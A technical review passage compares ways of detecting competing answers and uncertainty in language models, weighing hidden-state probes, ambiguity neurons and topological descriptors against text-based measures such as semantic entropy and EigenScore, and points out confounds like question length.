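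Shuffling labels, as Gao and colleagues did, is the right control for testing whether hidden states differ between two framings or two answers that are known in advance. It can't show that groups found by clustering are real. Clustering assigns labels to fit the hidden states, so shuffled labels will almost always fit worse, even if the hidden states all come from a single bell curve.

Some clusters match meaning only weakly. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b as it reasoned through a small maze. They averaged the layer-15 hidden states over each sentence of reasoning, reduced the averages for a sample of 25,000 sentences to 100 principal components, and ran *k*-means with 12 clusters. They compared the clusters with labels for each sentence's role in the reasoning, such as reading the maze or working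 out a move.

The normalised mutual information between the clusters and the labels was only 0.131, where 0 means two groupings are unrelated and 1 means they match exactly, so Okcu and colleagues refer to the clusters by number and don't treat them as categories of meaning. The labels came from a second use of gpt-oss-20b, and some of its categories were unreliable, which may explain part of the mismatch. The numbered clusters still carried some information, since one of them contained 14.0% of the sentences at which the model settled on a move, compared with 5.9% of sentences at similar positions elsewhere in the same reasoning. HDBSCAN, which doesn't have to assign every sentence to a cluster, left 77.1% of them unassigned.

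The same comparison is easy to make for candidate answers because their text is available. The groups in the hidden states probably reflect competing answers if they match groups formed by meaning, and still match them among answers of similar length and wording. Groups that match only the wording don't reflect competing answers.

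## Predicting disagreement from the question, without sampling answers

Running the model once on the question and using a probe to predict, from the question's hidden states, whether sampled answers would differ takes less compute than comparing candidate answers. The hidden states must contain this information in some form, because together with the model's weights they determine the probability of every possible answer. However, a simple probe may not be able to read it from a single layer.

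Such a probe predicts whether a question will produce disagreement, without using the competing answers. For the question about Myanmar's capital, it might give a 90% chance of disagreement, but its output wouldn't identify Naypyidaw and Yangon as the competing answers or show that the model is evenly split between them. It also needs labeled training questions, whereas a spread score can be computed for a single question.

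Some probes are trained to predict how much a model's sampled answers differ, and others to predict whether a question is ambiguous. Goloburda and colleagues found that models tend to answer the same reading of an ambiguous question each time, so even a perfect ambiguity detector could predict poorly whether the answers will differ.

### Semantic entropy probes

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes to predict semantic entropy. For each training question they sampled ten answers at temperature 1 and computed the entropy from the group sizes. They also had the model write its single most likely answer and stored the hidden state $h$ at one token and layer. The probe is a logistic regression,

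$$P(\text{high entropy})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

which fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to the training questions. A new question then needs only one hidden state and no sampling. The labels don't require anyone to know the right answers.

Logistic regression needs two classes, so the researchers divided the entropies $H_j$ at the threshold $\gamma$ that makes the two groups as tight as possible:

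$$\gamma^*=\arg\min_\gamma\sum_{H_j<\gamma}(H_j-\bar H_{\text{low}})^2+\sum_{H_j\ge\gamma}(H_j-\bar H_{\text{high}})^2.$$

This threshold can be too high to detect two competing answers. At the best division, every entropy is closer to its own group's average than to the other's, so the threshold is halfway between the two averages. In one test, the entropy of Llama-2-7B's answers to TriviaQA questions averaged 1.84. If the training questions were similar, the high group averaged at least 1.84 and the low group at least 0, so the threshold was at least 0.92. Ten answers split five to five have an entropy of only 0.693, so they would be labelled "low", like ten identical answers. A probe trained on these labels would learn to detect widely scattered answers but miss even splits between two.

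Kossen and colleagues tested probes on the last prompt token, which need only the question, and on the last answer token, which require the model to write one answer first. The answer-token probes predicted the high and low labels with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset, and the prompt-token probes did slightly worse. These tests used short answers from four models with up to 70 billion parameters. The probes also worked on full-sentence answers, where middle layers were more often the best.

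Part of this success came from a surface cue. On BioASQ, the AUROC for Llama-2-7B was very high even in early layers. The researchers attribute this to the dataset's many yes/no questions, which have few possible answers and so low entropy. A probe can score well on BioASQ just by recognising these questions.

To check whether the probes relied on such cues, they added a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions fell too, although it had not been trained on prompts with passages. This is encouraging, but the passage also made the prompts much longer, so an irrelevant passage of the same length would have been a useful control.

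The semantic entropy probes were meant mainly to detect wrong answers, and the main comparison was with probes trained directly on correctness. On the datasets used for training, the two kinds performed about equally, with average AUROC differences between −0.02 and 0.03. On new datasets, the semantic entropy probes did better by 0.02 to 0.11. Sampling ten answers and computing their semantic entropy worked better than either kind of probe.

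Kossen and colleagues suggest that entropy is a property of the model and so is easier to read from its hidden states than correctness, which depends on outside facts. The correctness probes may also have learned which topics the model tends to get wrong in one dataset, which would not help on another. But these transfer results measure how well the probes predict wrong answers, so they don't establish how well the entropy probes predict disagreement on unfamiliar questions.

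Later work has extended the method without changing its basic limits. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) trains semantic entropy probes for computer code, grouping sampled programs by what they do rather than by their text. *LProp* (2026), a study of uncertainty in AI agents, still uses the probes as a baseline. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the two classes with a probability distribution over answer meanings, which a small model predicts from the prompt. Its AUROC for detecting wrong answers fell by only 0.04 to 0.05 on a dataset it wasn't trained on. The predicted distribution could have two peaks, one for each rival answer, but this test used only its entropy.

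### What the text alone can predict

Any probe on a question's hidden states may be detecting something evident from the text, such as its length or topic. Akarlar's probe on the last prompt token, for example, did no better overall than a prediction from the prompt type alone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends training a second classifier only on features of the text, such as length, domain, year and keywords. Only the probe's improvement over this baseline is evidence of information inside the model. According to the paper, probing studies omit this control more often than any other.

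Probes on hidden states can have only a small advantage over simpler predictors. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) examined probes that predict whether a question can be answered. On the SelfAware dataset, they reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, while a classifier using only the question's words reached 0.87. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), hidden states predicted correct answers to logic problems with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.686 for prompt length and proof depth.

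That second study first made an easy mistake in its control. It compressed 24,576 hidden-state coordinates together with a handful of text features, which left the text features with almost no weight, so the combined probe performed just like the one with hidden states alone. The study fixed this by compressing only the hidden states and adding the text features afterwards.

Another check is to write questions whose wording suggests the wrong label. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this for probes that predict which capabilities a request needs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's accuracy fell from 94% on ordinary requests to 60% on misleading ones, but three text-based classifiers fell further, to between 36% and 39%. The probe relied partly on surface cues but also used information that those classifiers lacked.

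*Trick or Neat* (2025) varied ambiguous sentences by changing the word order and substituting synonyms. Linear probes still identified ambiguity well, in some cases with more than 90% accuracy, but asking the models directly was unreliable.

### Ambiguity neurons

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, reported that as few as one coordinate of the hidden state is enough to recognise an ambiguous question. They call such coordinates ambiguity-encoding neurons. They used questions from AmbigQA, which pairs ambiguous questions with clearer rewrites, and SituatedQA, where the answer depends on a time or place. For each dataset, they trained a probe on 400 ambiguous and 400 clear questions and tested it on 1,000 of each. The probe's input was the layer 14 hidden state, averaged over all the prompt's tokens.

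The researchers ranked the coordinates by their weight in the probe and added noise to the highest-ranked ones to see which mattered most. They then trained new probes on those coordinates alone.

| Model | Coordinates kept | AmbigQA, all coordinates | AmbigQA, kept only | SituatedQA, all coordinates | SituatedQA, kept only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 93.3% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 92.4% |
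| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 90.7% | 88.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 1 | 95.3% | 92.0% | 97.1% | 96.9% |

Guessing would give 50%, and the methods that prompted the models or compared their output entropies reached at most 62%. The same coordinates ranked highest in both datasets, and probes trained on one dataset worked well on the other.

The weakness is that the clear question in each pair is usually longer than the ambiguous one, because it contains added detail. For example, "Who was the president in 1989?" counts as ambiguous, and "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?" counts as clear. Both datasets have this feature, so transfer between them doesn't rule out length as the cue. Zhang and colleagues report no baseline that uses length alone.

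The single coordinate found in Mistral, number 2070, gives a specific reason to suspect that length influenced the result. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had already found that this coordinate of Mistral-7B has enormous, nearly constant values at a few tokens. *House of Cards* (2024) found that when the prompt begins with Mistral's start-of-text marker, the marker has such a value and the first punctuation mark no longer does.

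Averaging over tokens could turn this constant into a measure of length. Suppose the coordinate is 300 at the opening marker and 0 everywhere else. Its average is 30 in a prompt of 10 tokens and 25 in a prompt of 12, so the average determines the length exactly. Neither group makes this connection. They also studied slightly different versions of Mistral, although Sun and colleagues found that such coordinates mostly remain after fine-tuning. A probe trained on token counts would show how much of the 90% accuracy can be explained by length.

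Two further tests leave open whether the chosen coordinates represent ambiguity. The probes classed 89% to 99% of 1,000 mostly unambiguous TriviaQA questions as clear, but those questions tend to be long, so a length detector could do the same. Zhang and colleagues also changed the coordinates while the models answered ambiguous questions. Llama then declined to answer or asked for clarification in about half of the cases where it had answered directly before, and the other two models did so in 12% to 24%. The change in responses shows that the coordinates affect behaviour, but not that they represent ambiguity. Sun and colleagues found that setting four massive values to zero in LLaMA2-7B cut its average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%, so changing such a coordinate can disturb a model in many ways.

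### Vague medical questions

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, applied a similar probe to medicine, where a vague question can lead to unsafe advice. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to make clear exam questions from three datasets vague by removing details, using broader terms or adding mild contradictions. Two people checked 200 of the rewrites and judged 96% of them ambiguous. The researchers trained the probe on activations at the last prompt token, using a few hundred questions from MedQA and MedMCQA in both clear and vague versions. MedExQA, which covers different specialties, was the unfamiliar test set. The table gives the AUROC for telling vague questions from clear ones.

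| Model | Probe, MedQA | Probe, MedExQA | Semantic entropy, MedQA | Semantic entropy, MedExQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.548 | 0.531 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.989 | 0.887 | 0.560 | 0.577 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 0.998 | 0.955 | 0.612 | 0.561 |
| BioMistral-7B | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.445 | 0.619 |

On MedQA, the probe's scores follow the labels almost perfectly, while semantic entropy barely follows them. Liu and colleagues present this gap as an advantage of the probe, but it also means that the probe's scores have little to do with how much the sampled answers differ, so the probe isn't predicting disagreement. Making these questions vaguer mostly didn't make the models' answers more varied.

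AUROCs this close to 1 could also reflect a surface cue. The paper describes the paired questions as differing only in ambiguity, but its example pair also differs in length, detail and vocabulary. The clear version has about 95 words, including a temperature, a blood pressure and terms such as "costovertebral angle tenderness", while the vague version has 37 words, no numbers and only everyday language. Exam writers wrote the clear text and GPT-4o wrote the vague text, so the probe might also be detecting writing style. None of the baselines is a classifier trained on the questions' words or length.

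A probe trained on only one dataset still reached an AUROC of at least 0.856 on the others. This transfer doesn't remove the concern, because the same model made all the rewrites with the same instructions, so a detector of short, plain questions might also score that high.

When the probe flagged a question, a final experiment replaced that question with its clear version, as if the user had clarified it. The models' accuracy rose by 5 to 18 percentage points. Every question in this test was vague, so a system that always asked for clarification would probably have done at least as well.

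### The shape of a question's hidden states

In *TIPS*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) keep the hidden states of all the prompt's tokens instead of averaging them or choosing one. At a given layer, the tokens of a question form a cloud of points, one per token. They reduce the number of dimensions, then describe the cloud's shape with persistent homology, a method from topology that records which gaps and holes last as the distance scale changes.

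Four points lie on a line at 0, 1, 5 and 6, and we link any two that are no further apart than a chosen distance. Below a distance of 1, all four points are separate. At 1, each outer point joins its neighbour, leaving two pieces, which merge at 4. The merging distances are 1, 1 and 4, and the last is larger because of the wide gap between the points at 1 and 5.

Loops need at least two dimensions. The corners of a square with sides of length 1 join into a ring around an empty centre at a distance of 1. At 1.41, the diagonals connect and fill the centre, so the loop lasts for 0.41. TIPS describes each question with three numbers for merging and four for loops.

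| Descriptor | Two pairs on a line | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Average merging distance | 2 | 1 |
| Evenness of merging distances | 0.79 | 1 |
| Share of the total in the five largest | 1 | 1 |
| Total lifetime of loops, divided by the cloud's width | 0 | 0.29 |
| Longest lifetime of a loop, divided by the width | 0 | 0.29 |
| Evenness of loop lifetimes | 0 | 0 |
| Whether there is any loop | 0 | 1 |

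In TIPS, each point is a word of the question, so the two pairs are not two competing answers, though they look like them. The paper proves that the descriptors can separate clear from ambiguous questions if the words are arranged much like the possible answers, with gaps or loops when the question has several. The proof assumes this similarity and does not show how often it holds.

A logistic regression then used the seven numbers to classify the questions. For AmbigQA it labeled each question as ambiguous or clear, and for CLAMBER it assigned each question to one of nine classes, eight of them kinds of flawed question. The table shows the macro-F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for each class, over eight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

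| Method | AmbigQA | CLAMBER |
|---|---|---|
| All seven descriptors | 78.6% | 39.4% |
| Three merging descriptors | 78.6% | 36.5% |
| Four loop descriptors | 66.7% | 25.3% |
| Seven ambiguity neurons | 75.5% | 36.6% |
| Best prompting method | 54.1% | 35.8% |

The lead over the ambiguity neurons is modest, and the neurons did better on AmbigQA in three of the eight models. The neurons also did much worse here than in the original study. For Llama 3.1 8B on AmbigQA, seven neurons scored 73.8%, whereas Zhang and colleagues reported 88.6% with three. The cause is unclear, but the gap suggests that results from this dataset depend heavily on the details of the test.

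Length is again a plausible explanation for part of the AmbigQA result. A question with 11 tokens has ten merging distances, so the five largest must make up at least half of the total. With 21 tokens, the minimum is only a quarter. This descriptor therefore tends to fall as questions get longer, and the clear questions are again rewrites with added detail. The loop descriptors don't improve the AmbigQA score, so they don't help rule out this explanation. The eight models' scores were also close, between 78.0% and 79.3%, as one would expect if the descriptors mostly captured a property of the text. Jiang, Tang and colleagues report no comparison with length, and they trained and tested on the same dataset each time.

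On CLAMBER, the classifier detected every prompt in which worked examples contradicted the question, perhaps because such prompts have a distinctive format. But it labelled only 27% to 33% of the clear questions as clear and the rest as flawed, which is a serious problem for its use as a warning.

TIPS also uses the descriptors to change how a model responds. For each question, it finds training questions with similar descriptors, some where the model asked for clarification or declined to answer and some where it answered directly. It then adds the difference between the two groups' average hidden states to the model's hidden states. On questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B had answered without mentioning the ambiguity, this produced an acceptable response 51% of the time, compared with 27% for a method that changes only seven ambiguity neurons.

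The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the descriptors, because TIPS changes every coordinate and the other method changes only seven. Choosing the training questions at random would have been a fairer baseline. The scoring is also lenient toward any model that asks for clarification. For example, when the steered Llama was asked for the most common type used in printing, it replied that it wasn't familiar with the term "type", and the judge, GPT-4.1, counted this as acceptable.

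## Comparison with measures that use only the sampled text

Sampling ten answers about Myanmar's capital and counting how many name Naypyidaw and how many name Yangon shows how the answers are split. Reading the activations as well is worthwhile only if they sort the answers more accurately than comparing the texts does, reveal answers that the ten samples missed, or help to tell right answers from wrong ones.

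Nearly all published comparisons concern the last of these, so they provide little direct evidence about detecting competing answers. They can still show whether hidden states contain useful information that the text lacks.

### EigenScore on newer models

EigenScore's inventors tested it on models that are now old. Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is the Key*, reran it on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and compared it with several methods that use only text:

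- SelfCheck-Prompt samples 20 more answers and asks a language model whether each one supports the answer under test.
- SelfCheck-MQAG turns the answer into multiple-choice questions and checks whether the samples lead to the same choices.
- SAC³ rewords the question and checks whether the answer stays the same.
- ConFactCheck, Gupta and colleagues' own method, turns each key fact in the answer into a new question and checks whether the model gives the same fact again.

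The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that a method flags. Random guessing scores the share of wrong answers in the data rather than 0.5.

| Method | Natural Questions, Llama | Natural Questions, Qwen | HotpotQA, Llama | HotpotQA, Qwen | WebQA, Llama | WebQA, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
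| EigenScore | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| SelfCheck-Prompt | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| SelfCheck-MQAG | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| SAC³ | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| ConFactCheck | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

SelfCheck-Prompt beat EigenScore by a wide margin on Natural Questions and on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. On WebQA, a set of simpler factual questions, EigenScore did better when the model was Llama, and the two measures tied when it was Qwen.

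EigenScore may have performed close to guessing on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Gupta and colleagues report that three other models, from Microsoft's Phi-3 family, gave wrong answers 54% to 65% of the time on Natural Questions and 60% to 69% of the time on HotpotQA. If Llama and Qwen were wrong about as often, guessing would have matched most of EigenScore's results on these two datasets.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to EigenScore. SelfCheck-Prompt had twice as many samples and used a language model to judge each one. EigenScore was also only a baseline here, and its performance depends on the layer and the temperature, which researchers seldom tune as carefully for baselines as for their own methods. Even so, the test provides no evidence that using the model's own hidden states works better than a good comparison of the texts.

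### Semantic entropy against scores from a single answer

Gupta and colleagues left out semantic entropy. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) included it but left out EigenScore, so the two studies can't be used to rank semantic entropy against EigenScore. The second study does compare semantic entropy with three methods that use the hidden states of a single answer.

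Chain-of-Embeddings needs no training and measures how far and at what angle the hidden state moves from each layer to the next. SAPLMA is a classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the last token's hidden state. SIVR (Sequential Internal Variance Representation), the researchers' own method, is also a trained classifier, but it uses every token of the answer.

For each token, SIVR measures how much the hidden state varies between layers. One of its measures is the circular variance,

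$$c_t=1-\left\lVert\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\hat h_t^{\ell}\right\rVert,$$

where $\hat h_t^{\ell}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ at layer $\ell$, rescaled to length 1. It is 0 if the vectors at all layers point the same way and approaches 1 if they point in many directions. The second measure is a log-determinant like EigenScore's, computed over the layers of one token instead of over several answers. The third is the entropy of the next-token probabilities. SIVR's input also includes a compressed version of the hidden states themselves.

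The table shows the AUROC for detecting wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B. SciQ contains science questions, MedMCQA contains medical exam questions, and MGSM and MATH contain math problems.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Chain-of-Embeddings | SAPLMA | SIVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.817 | 0.651 | 0.837 | 0.895 |
| SciQ | 0.790 | 0.696 | 0.874 | 0.878 |
| MedMCQA | 0.670 | 0.565 | 0.635 | 0.760 |
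| MGSM | 0.660 | 0.522 | 0.810 | 0.890 |
| MATH | 0.736 | 0.709 | 0.799 | 0.791 |
| MMLU | 0.506 | 0.505 | 0.546 | 0.641 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.625 | 0.540 | 0.614 | 0.683 |

Semantic entropy, which uses only the sampled text, beat Chain-of-Embeddings, which uses hidden activations, in 19 of 21 comparisons across three models and these seven datasets. Neither method requires training. Methods trained on hidden activations usually did better than semantic entropy, with SAPLMA beating it in 14 of the 21 comparisons and SIVR in 20.

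The order changed back when the training questions came from a different dataset. Srey and colleagues tested this with Mistral's Ministral-8B. The table gives the average AUROC over the same seven datasets. Semantic entropy has the same value in both columns because it needs no training.

| Method | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on compressed hidden states | 0.712 | 0.494 |
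| Classifier on SIVR's three measures | 0.727 | 0.606 |
| Full SIVR | 0.733 | 0.587 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.663 | 0.663 |

The classifier on hidden states did no better than guessing on unfamiliar questions. Much of what it had learned was probably specific to one dataset, such as which topics the model tended to get wrong.

Some of SIVR's success also comes from the next-token probabilities, which don't require hidden states. On TriviaQA with Ministral-8B, a classifier using only the two measures of variation between layers had an AUROC of 0.699. Adding the entropy of the next-token probabilities raised this to 0.838, but the entropy alone, without any training, reached 0.814.

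### EigenScore's formula on outside embeddings

EigenScore combines a formula with a choice of vectors, so its results don't show which of the two matters. A similar formula applied to vectors from another model helps to separate them. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Volume*, sampled 20 answers per question at temperature 1 and had a separate model turn each finished text into an embedding. They rescaled each embedding to length 1, reduced the number of dimensions and computed

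$$\ln\det(V^\top V+\varepsilon I),$$

where the columns of $V$ are the reduced embeddings and $\varepsilon=10^{-10}$. Without the $\varepsilon$ term, the determinant is the squared volume of the box that the vectors span, which is 0 if two of them are identical.

Their main results are for Llama-3.2-1B, on equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

| Method | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
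| Lexical similarity | 0.733 | 0.624 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.739 | 0.649 |
| Semantic Volume | 0.797 | 0.688 |

A determinant score can therefore beat semantic entropy without access to the model's hidden states. Li and colleagues didn't test EigenScore, but their study and the original EigenScore study both include lexical similarity, which can serve as a rough common baseline. Semantic Volume beat lexical similarity by 0.064 on each dataset. EigenScore, tested with LLaMA-7B, beat it by 0.066 on SQuAD and 0.001 on TriviaQA. The studies used different models, sample sizes and definitions of a correct answer, so this is only weak evidence that the formula matters more than the source of the vectors.

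Lee and colleagues compared the sources more directly in a test on mathematics steps. Hidden states from the model that wrote the text produced only slightly better groups than hidden states from a second model.

Semantic Volume detects an even split poorly, for the same reason as EigenScore. Suppose again that answers naming the same city have identical vectors and answers naming different cities have perpendicular ones. On a scale where ten identical answers score 0 and ten answers naming ten different cities score 1, the nine-to-one split scores 0.112 and the even split scores 0.117.

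The tiny $\varepsilon$ also makes the score very sensitive to wording. A completely different answer adds an eigenvalue of 1, which raises the score by ln(1/10⁻¹⁰) = 23.0. A slight rewording that adds an eigenvalue of 0.01 raises it by 18.4, or 80% as much. With EigenScore's larger floor of 0.001, the same rewording raises the score by about 35% as much as a different answer does. Semantic Volume may therefore be poor at detecting two rival answers, despite its good results on wrong answers.

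Li and colleagues also used the method to detect ambiguous questions, by asking Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 20 paraphrases of each question and measuring their spread. The F1 score was 0.676 on AmbigQA and 0.691 on CLAMBER. Half the questions in each set were ambiguous, so calling every question ambiguous would score 0.667. Accuracy was only 56% and 58%. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) suggests that the method does poorly because a paraphrase can keep only one reading of the question, which removes the ambiguity.

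### False answers that the model repeats

If a model names Yangon ten times, neither the texts nor the hidden states give any warning that the answer is wrong.

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this flaw affects most of the field, because the usual measures of uncertainty are forms of clustering. Semantic entropy sorts answers into groups explicitly. A second family builds a network from the similarities between answers and uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of its normalised Laplacian,

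$$U=\sum_k\max(0,\,1-\lambda_k),$$

which equals the number of groups if the groups are perfectly separate. A third measure, P(true), asks the model whether its answer is true and reads off the probability of "True". Chen, Da and colleagues call this clustering too, because hidden states for high and low values of P(true) lie in different regions of a plot. That is a much looser use of the word, since P(true) doesn't compare several answers. But their main point doesn't depend on it, because a model can be sure of a false answer on all three measures.

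They also found that the measures differ in which questions they rate as uncertain. They tested Qwen2.5-32B on QASC, a set of school science questions. For each pair of measures, they took the questions each rated most uncertain and divided the number in both sets by the number in at least one. The last row shows the value expected from two random selections.

| Pair | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 30% |
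|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy and eigenvalues | 0.134 | 0.166 | 0.266 |
| Semantic entropy and P(true) | 0.080 | 0.159 | 0.229 |
| Eigenvalues and P(true) | 0.224 | 0.319 | 0.404 |
| Random selections | 0.053 | 0.111 | 0.176 |

Semantic entropy and the eigenvalue measure overlap surprisingly little, given that both describe the same sampled answers. Their definitions may explain part of this. When ten answers form two fully separate groups, the eigenvalue measure is 2 whether the split is five-to-five or nine-to-one, but semantic entropy is more than twice as high for the even split. Ties may also contribute, since a capable model answers many easy questions the same way every time, which gives those questions equal scores and makes their order arbitrary.

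The position paper itself considers the best reply to its argument, which is that these measures describe what a model believes, and those beliefs need not be true. It answers that a measure that reports high confidence in a false answer is no use as a safeguard. That is a strong objection to using consistency to catch errors, but it does not apply to using consistency to find competing answers. If a model names Yangon every time, it has no competing answer, and a method that finds one group is right.

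Their preferred remedy is to train on labels for right and wrong answers, as SAPLMA does. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that this also struggles with an important kind of error, in which an association the model has learned leads it to a wrong answer. In their example, a model may have learned a strong link between Barack Obama and Chicago, which helps it answer some questions about Obama correctly but can also lead it to name Chicago as his birthplace instead of Honolulu.

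Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B completed 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. The researchers then blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. A wrong answer counted as "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as "unassociated" otherwise. The table compares each kind of wrong answer with correct answers. The first three rows use the hidden state at the last prompt token.

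| Measure | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 0.002 | 0.397 | −0.001 | 0.327 |
| Davies–Bouldin index | 14.22 | 0.93 | 25.25 | 1.13 |
| AUROC of a trained probe | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| AUROC of consistency over five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Associated errors were hard to detect with either the probe or text consistency. The probe clearly outperformed text consistency on unassociated errors, but on associated errors it led by 0.07 in Llama and 0.01 in Mistral, even though it was trained on 2,000 labelled examples.

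The silhouette can miss real groups in many dimensions, so the probe's modest AUROC is better evidence of a large overlap. The separation of unassociated errors may also reflect how famous the person is. For Llama, the person's Wikipedia page views alone distinguished these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87.

Only 16% of Llama's wrong answers were associated errors, so a consistency measure can miss most associated errors and still have a high average score. The share depends heavily on which person the question is about. For the people with the most page views, 14% of all answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so associated errors made up 29% of mistakes. For the least-viewed people, they made up about 1% of mistakes.

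The groups in this study consist of prompts about different people. They say nothing about whether ten candidate answers to one question would separate.

### Questions with several right answers

Competing answers may all be correct, and a high uncertainty score then wrongly suggests an error. *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024) examined this with 2,042 questions that each have several answers, such as the judges in the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*. Measures based on next-token probabilities mostly became less accurate. For Qwen1.5-7B on world-knowledge questions, the AUROC of entropy at an answer's first token fell from 0.72 when questions had one right answer to 0.64 when they had several. For Mistral-7B, it stayed at 0.69. Consistency across five sampled responses remained a useful sign of correctness.

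Consistency may have held up because the questions asked for the full list. A model that knows all three judges can name them every time, so its responses don't have to differ. *Why Don't You Know?* starts from questions in the same dataset but asks for only one of the valid answers, so a model that knows several can vary its answer. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio, averaged over five models. This ratio measures how much accuracy improves when a system rejects its most uncertain answers first, with 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. For vague questions, only a request for clarification counted as correct.

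| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with vague questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Semantic Density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| Eigenvalues of a similarity network | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0.427 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 measures tested did worse when a question had several right answers, and their ranking changed. Semantic Density, which combines token probabilities with similarity of meaning, was the best measure when there was one right answer, but semantic entropy rose from sixth place to first when there were several.

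Scores based on hidden states would probably have the same problem, although this study didn't test them. The hidden states for "Royalists" and "Parliamentarians" should lie apart whether or not both answers are correct. In reviewing earlier work for their study of vague medical questions, Liu and colleagues also list methods based on internal representations among those that get worse on ambiguous questions.

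Hidden states are better than sampled text for recognising some ambiguous questions. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, measured how well different scores identify questions with more than one plausible answer. This is one of the few comparisons that don't test how well scores detect errors. They trained probes on the hidden state at the last token of an answer from Llama-3.1-8B, and computed the text-based measures from ten more samples.

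| Score | AUROC, AmbigQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, NatConfQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, layer 15 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Probe, last layer | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Number of groups by meaning | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

The probes had a clear lead only on AmbigQA, where people labelled the questions. A language model labelled the questions in TriviaQA. NatConfQA, which has yes/no questions with conflicting evidence, has only 234 training questions.

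The AmbigQA result also supports the suspicion that length inflated earlier results on ambiguity neurons. Staliūnaitė and colleagues note that the question pairs in Zhang and colleagues' study differ in surface form. They instead compared original questions with one another and obtained an AUROC of 0.73, which is far weaker than the earlier results. Even this figure may partly reflect surface cues.

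The bottom row of the table may matter more for detecting competing answers. On AmbigQA, the number of groups that ten sampled answers fell into was barely related to whether the question was ambiguous, so a probe that recognises ambiguous questions is mostly not detecting a split in the model's answers.

When the sampled answers do differ, ambiguity in the question can mislead an error detector. "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" has two valid answers, 256 in total and 21 before the difficulty stops rising. A predictor based on semantic entropy gave a 73.8% chance of error. When Staliūnaitė and colleagues added an estimate of the question's ambiguity, the predicted chance fell to 0.0%. They also cite a proof by Tomov and colleagues (2025) that the consistency of a model's answers is guaranteed to track its lack of knowledge only when the question is unambiguous.

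Adding the ambiguity estimate also helped on average. For Qwen3-14B, it raised the prediction rejection ratio of semantic entropy from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA and from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA. Using the dataset's own ambiguity labels instead raised it only to 0.471 and 0.673. Staliūnaitė and colleagues think the estimates work better because they are probabilities rather than yes/no labels. The estimates may also contain other information about likely errors, since the model that produces them takes uncertainty scores as input.

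A direct test of competing answers would instead predict whether a question has two common answers. Researchers could sample 200 answers to each question and group them by meaning to see whether two are common. They could then test how well ten of those samples predict this, first using the text alone and then adding the hidden states. Counting the answers in the ten texts would be a strong baseline, and hidden states could improve on it mainly when the ten samples miss the second answer.

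### Cost and access

The methods differ in how many answers they need and in their other requirements. The table uses the sample sizes from the studies above. Any method also needs some labelled examples to choose a good cut-off.

| Method | Answers per question | Second model | Hidden states | Labelled answers for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 10 | compares meanings | no | none |
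| SelfCheck-Prompt | 20 | judges each sample | no | none |
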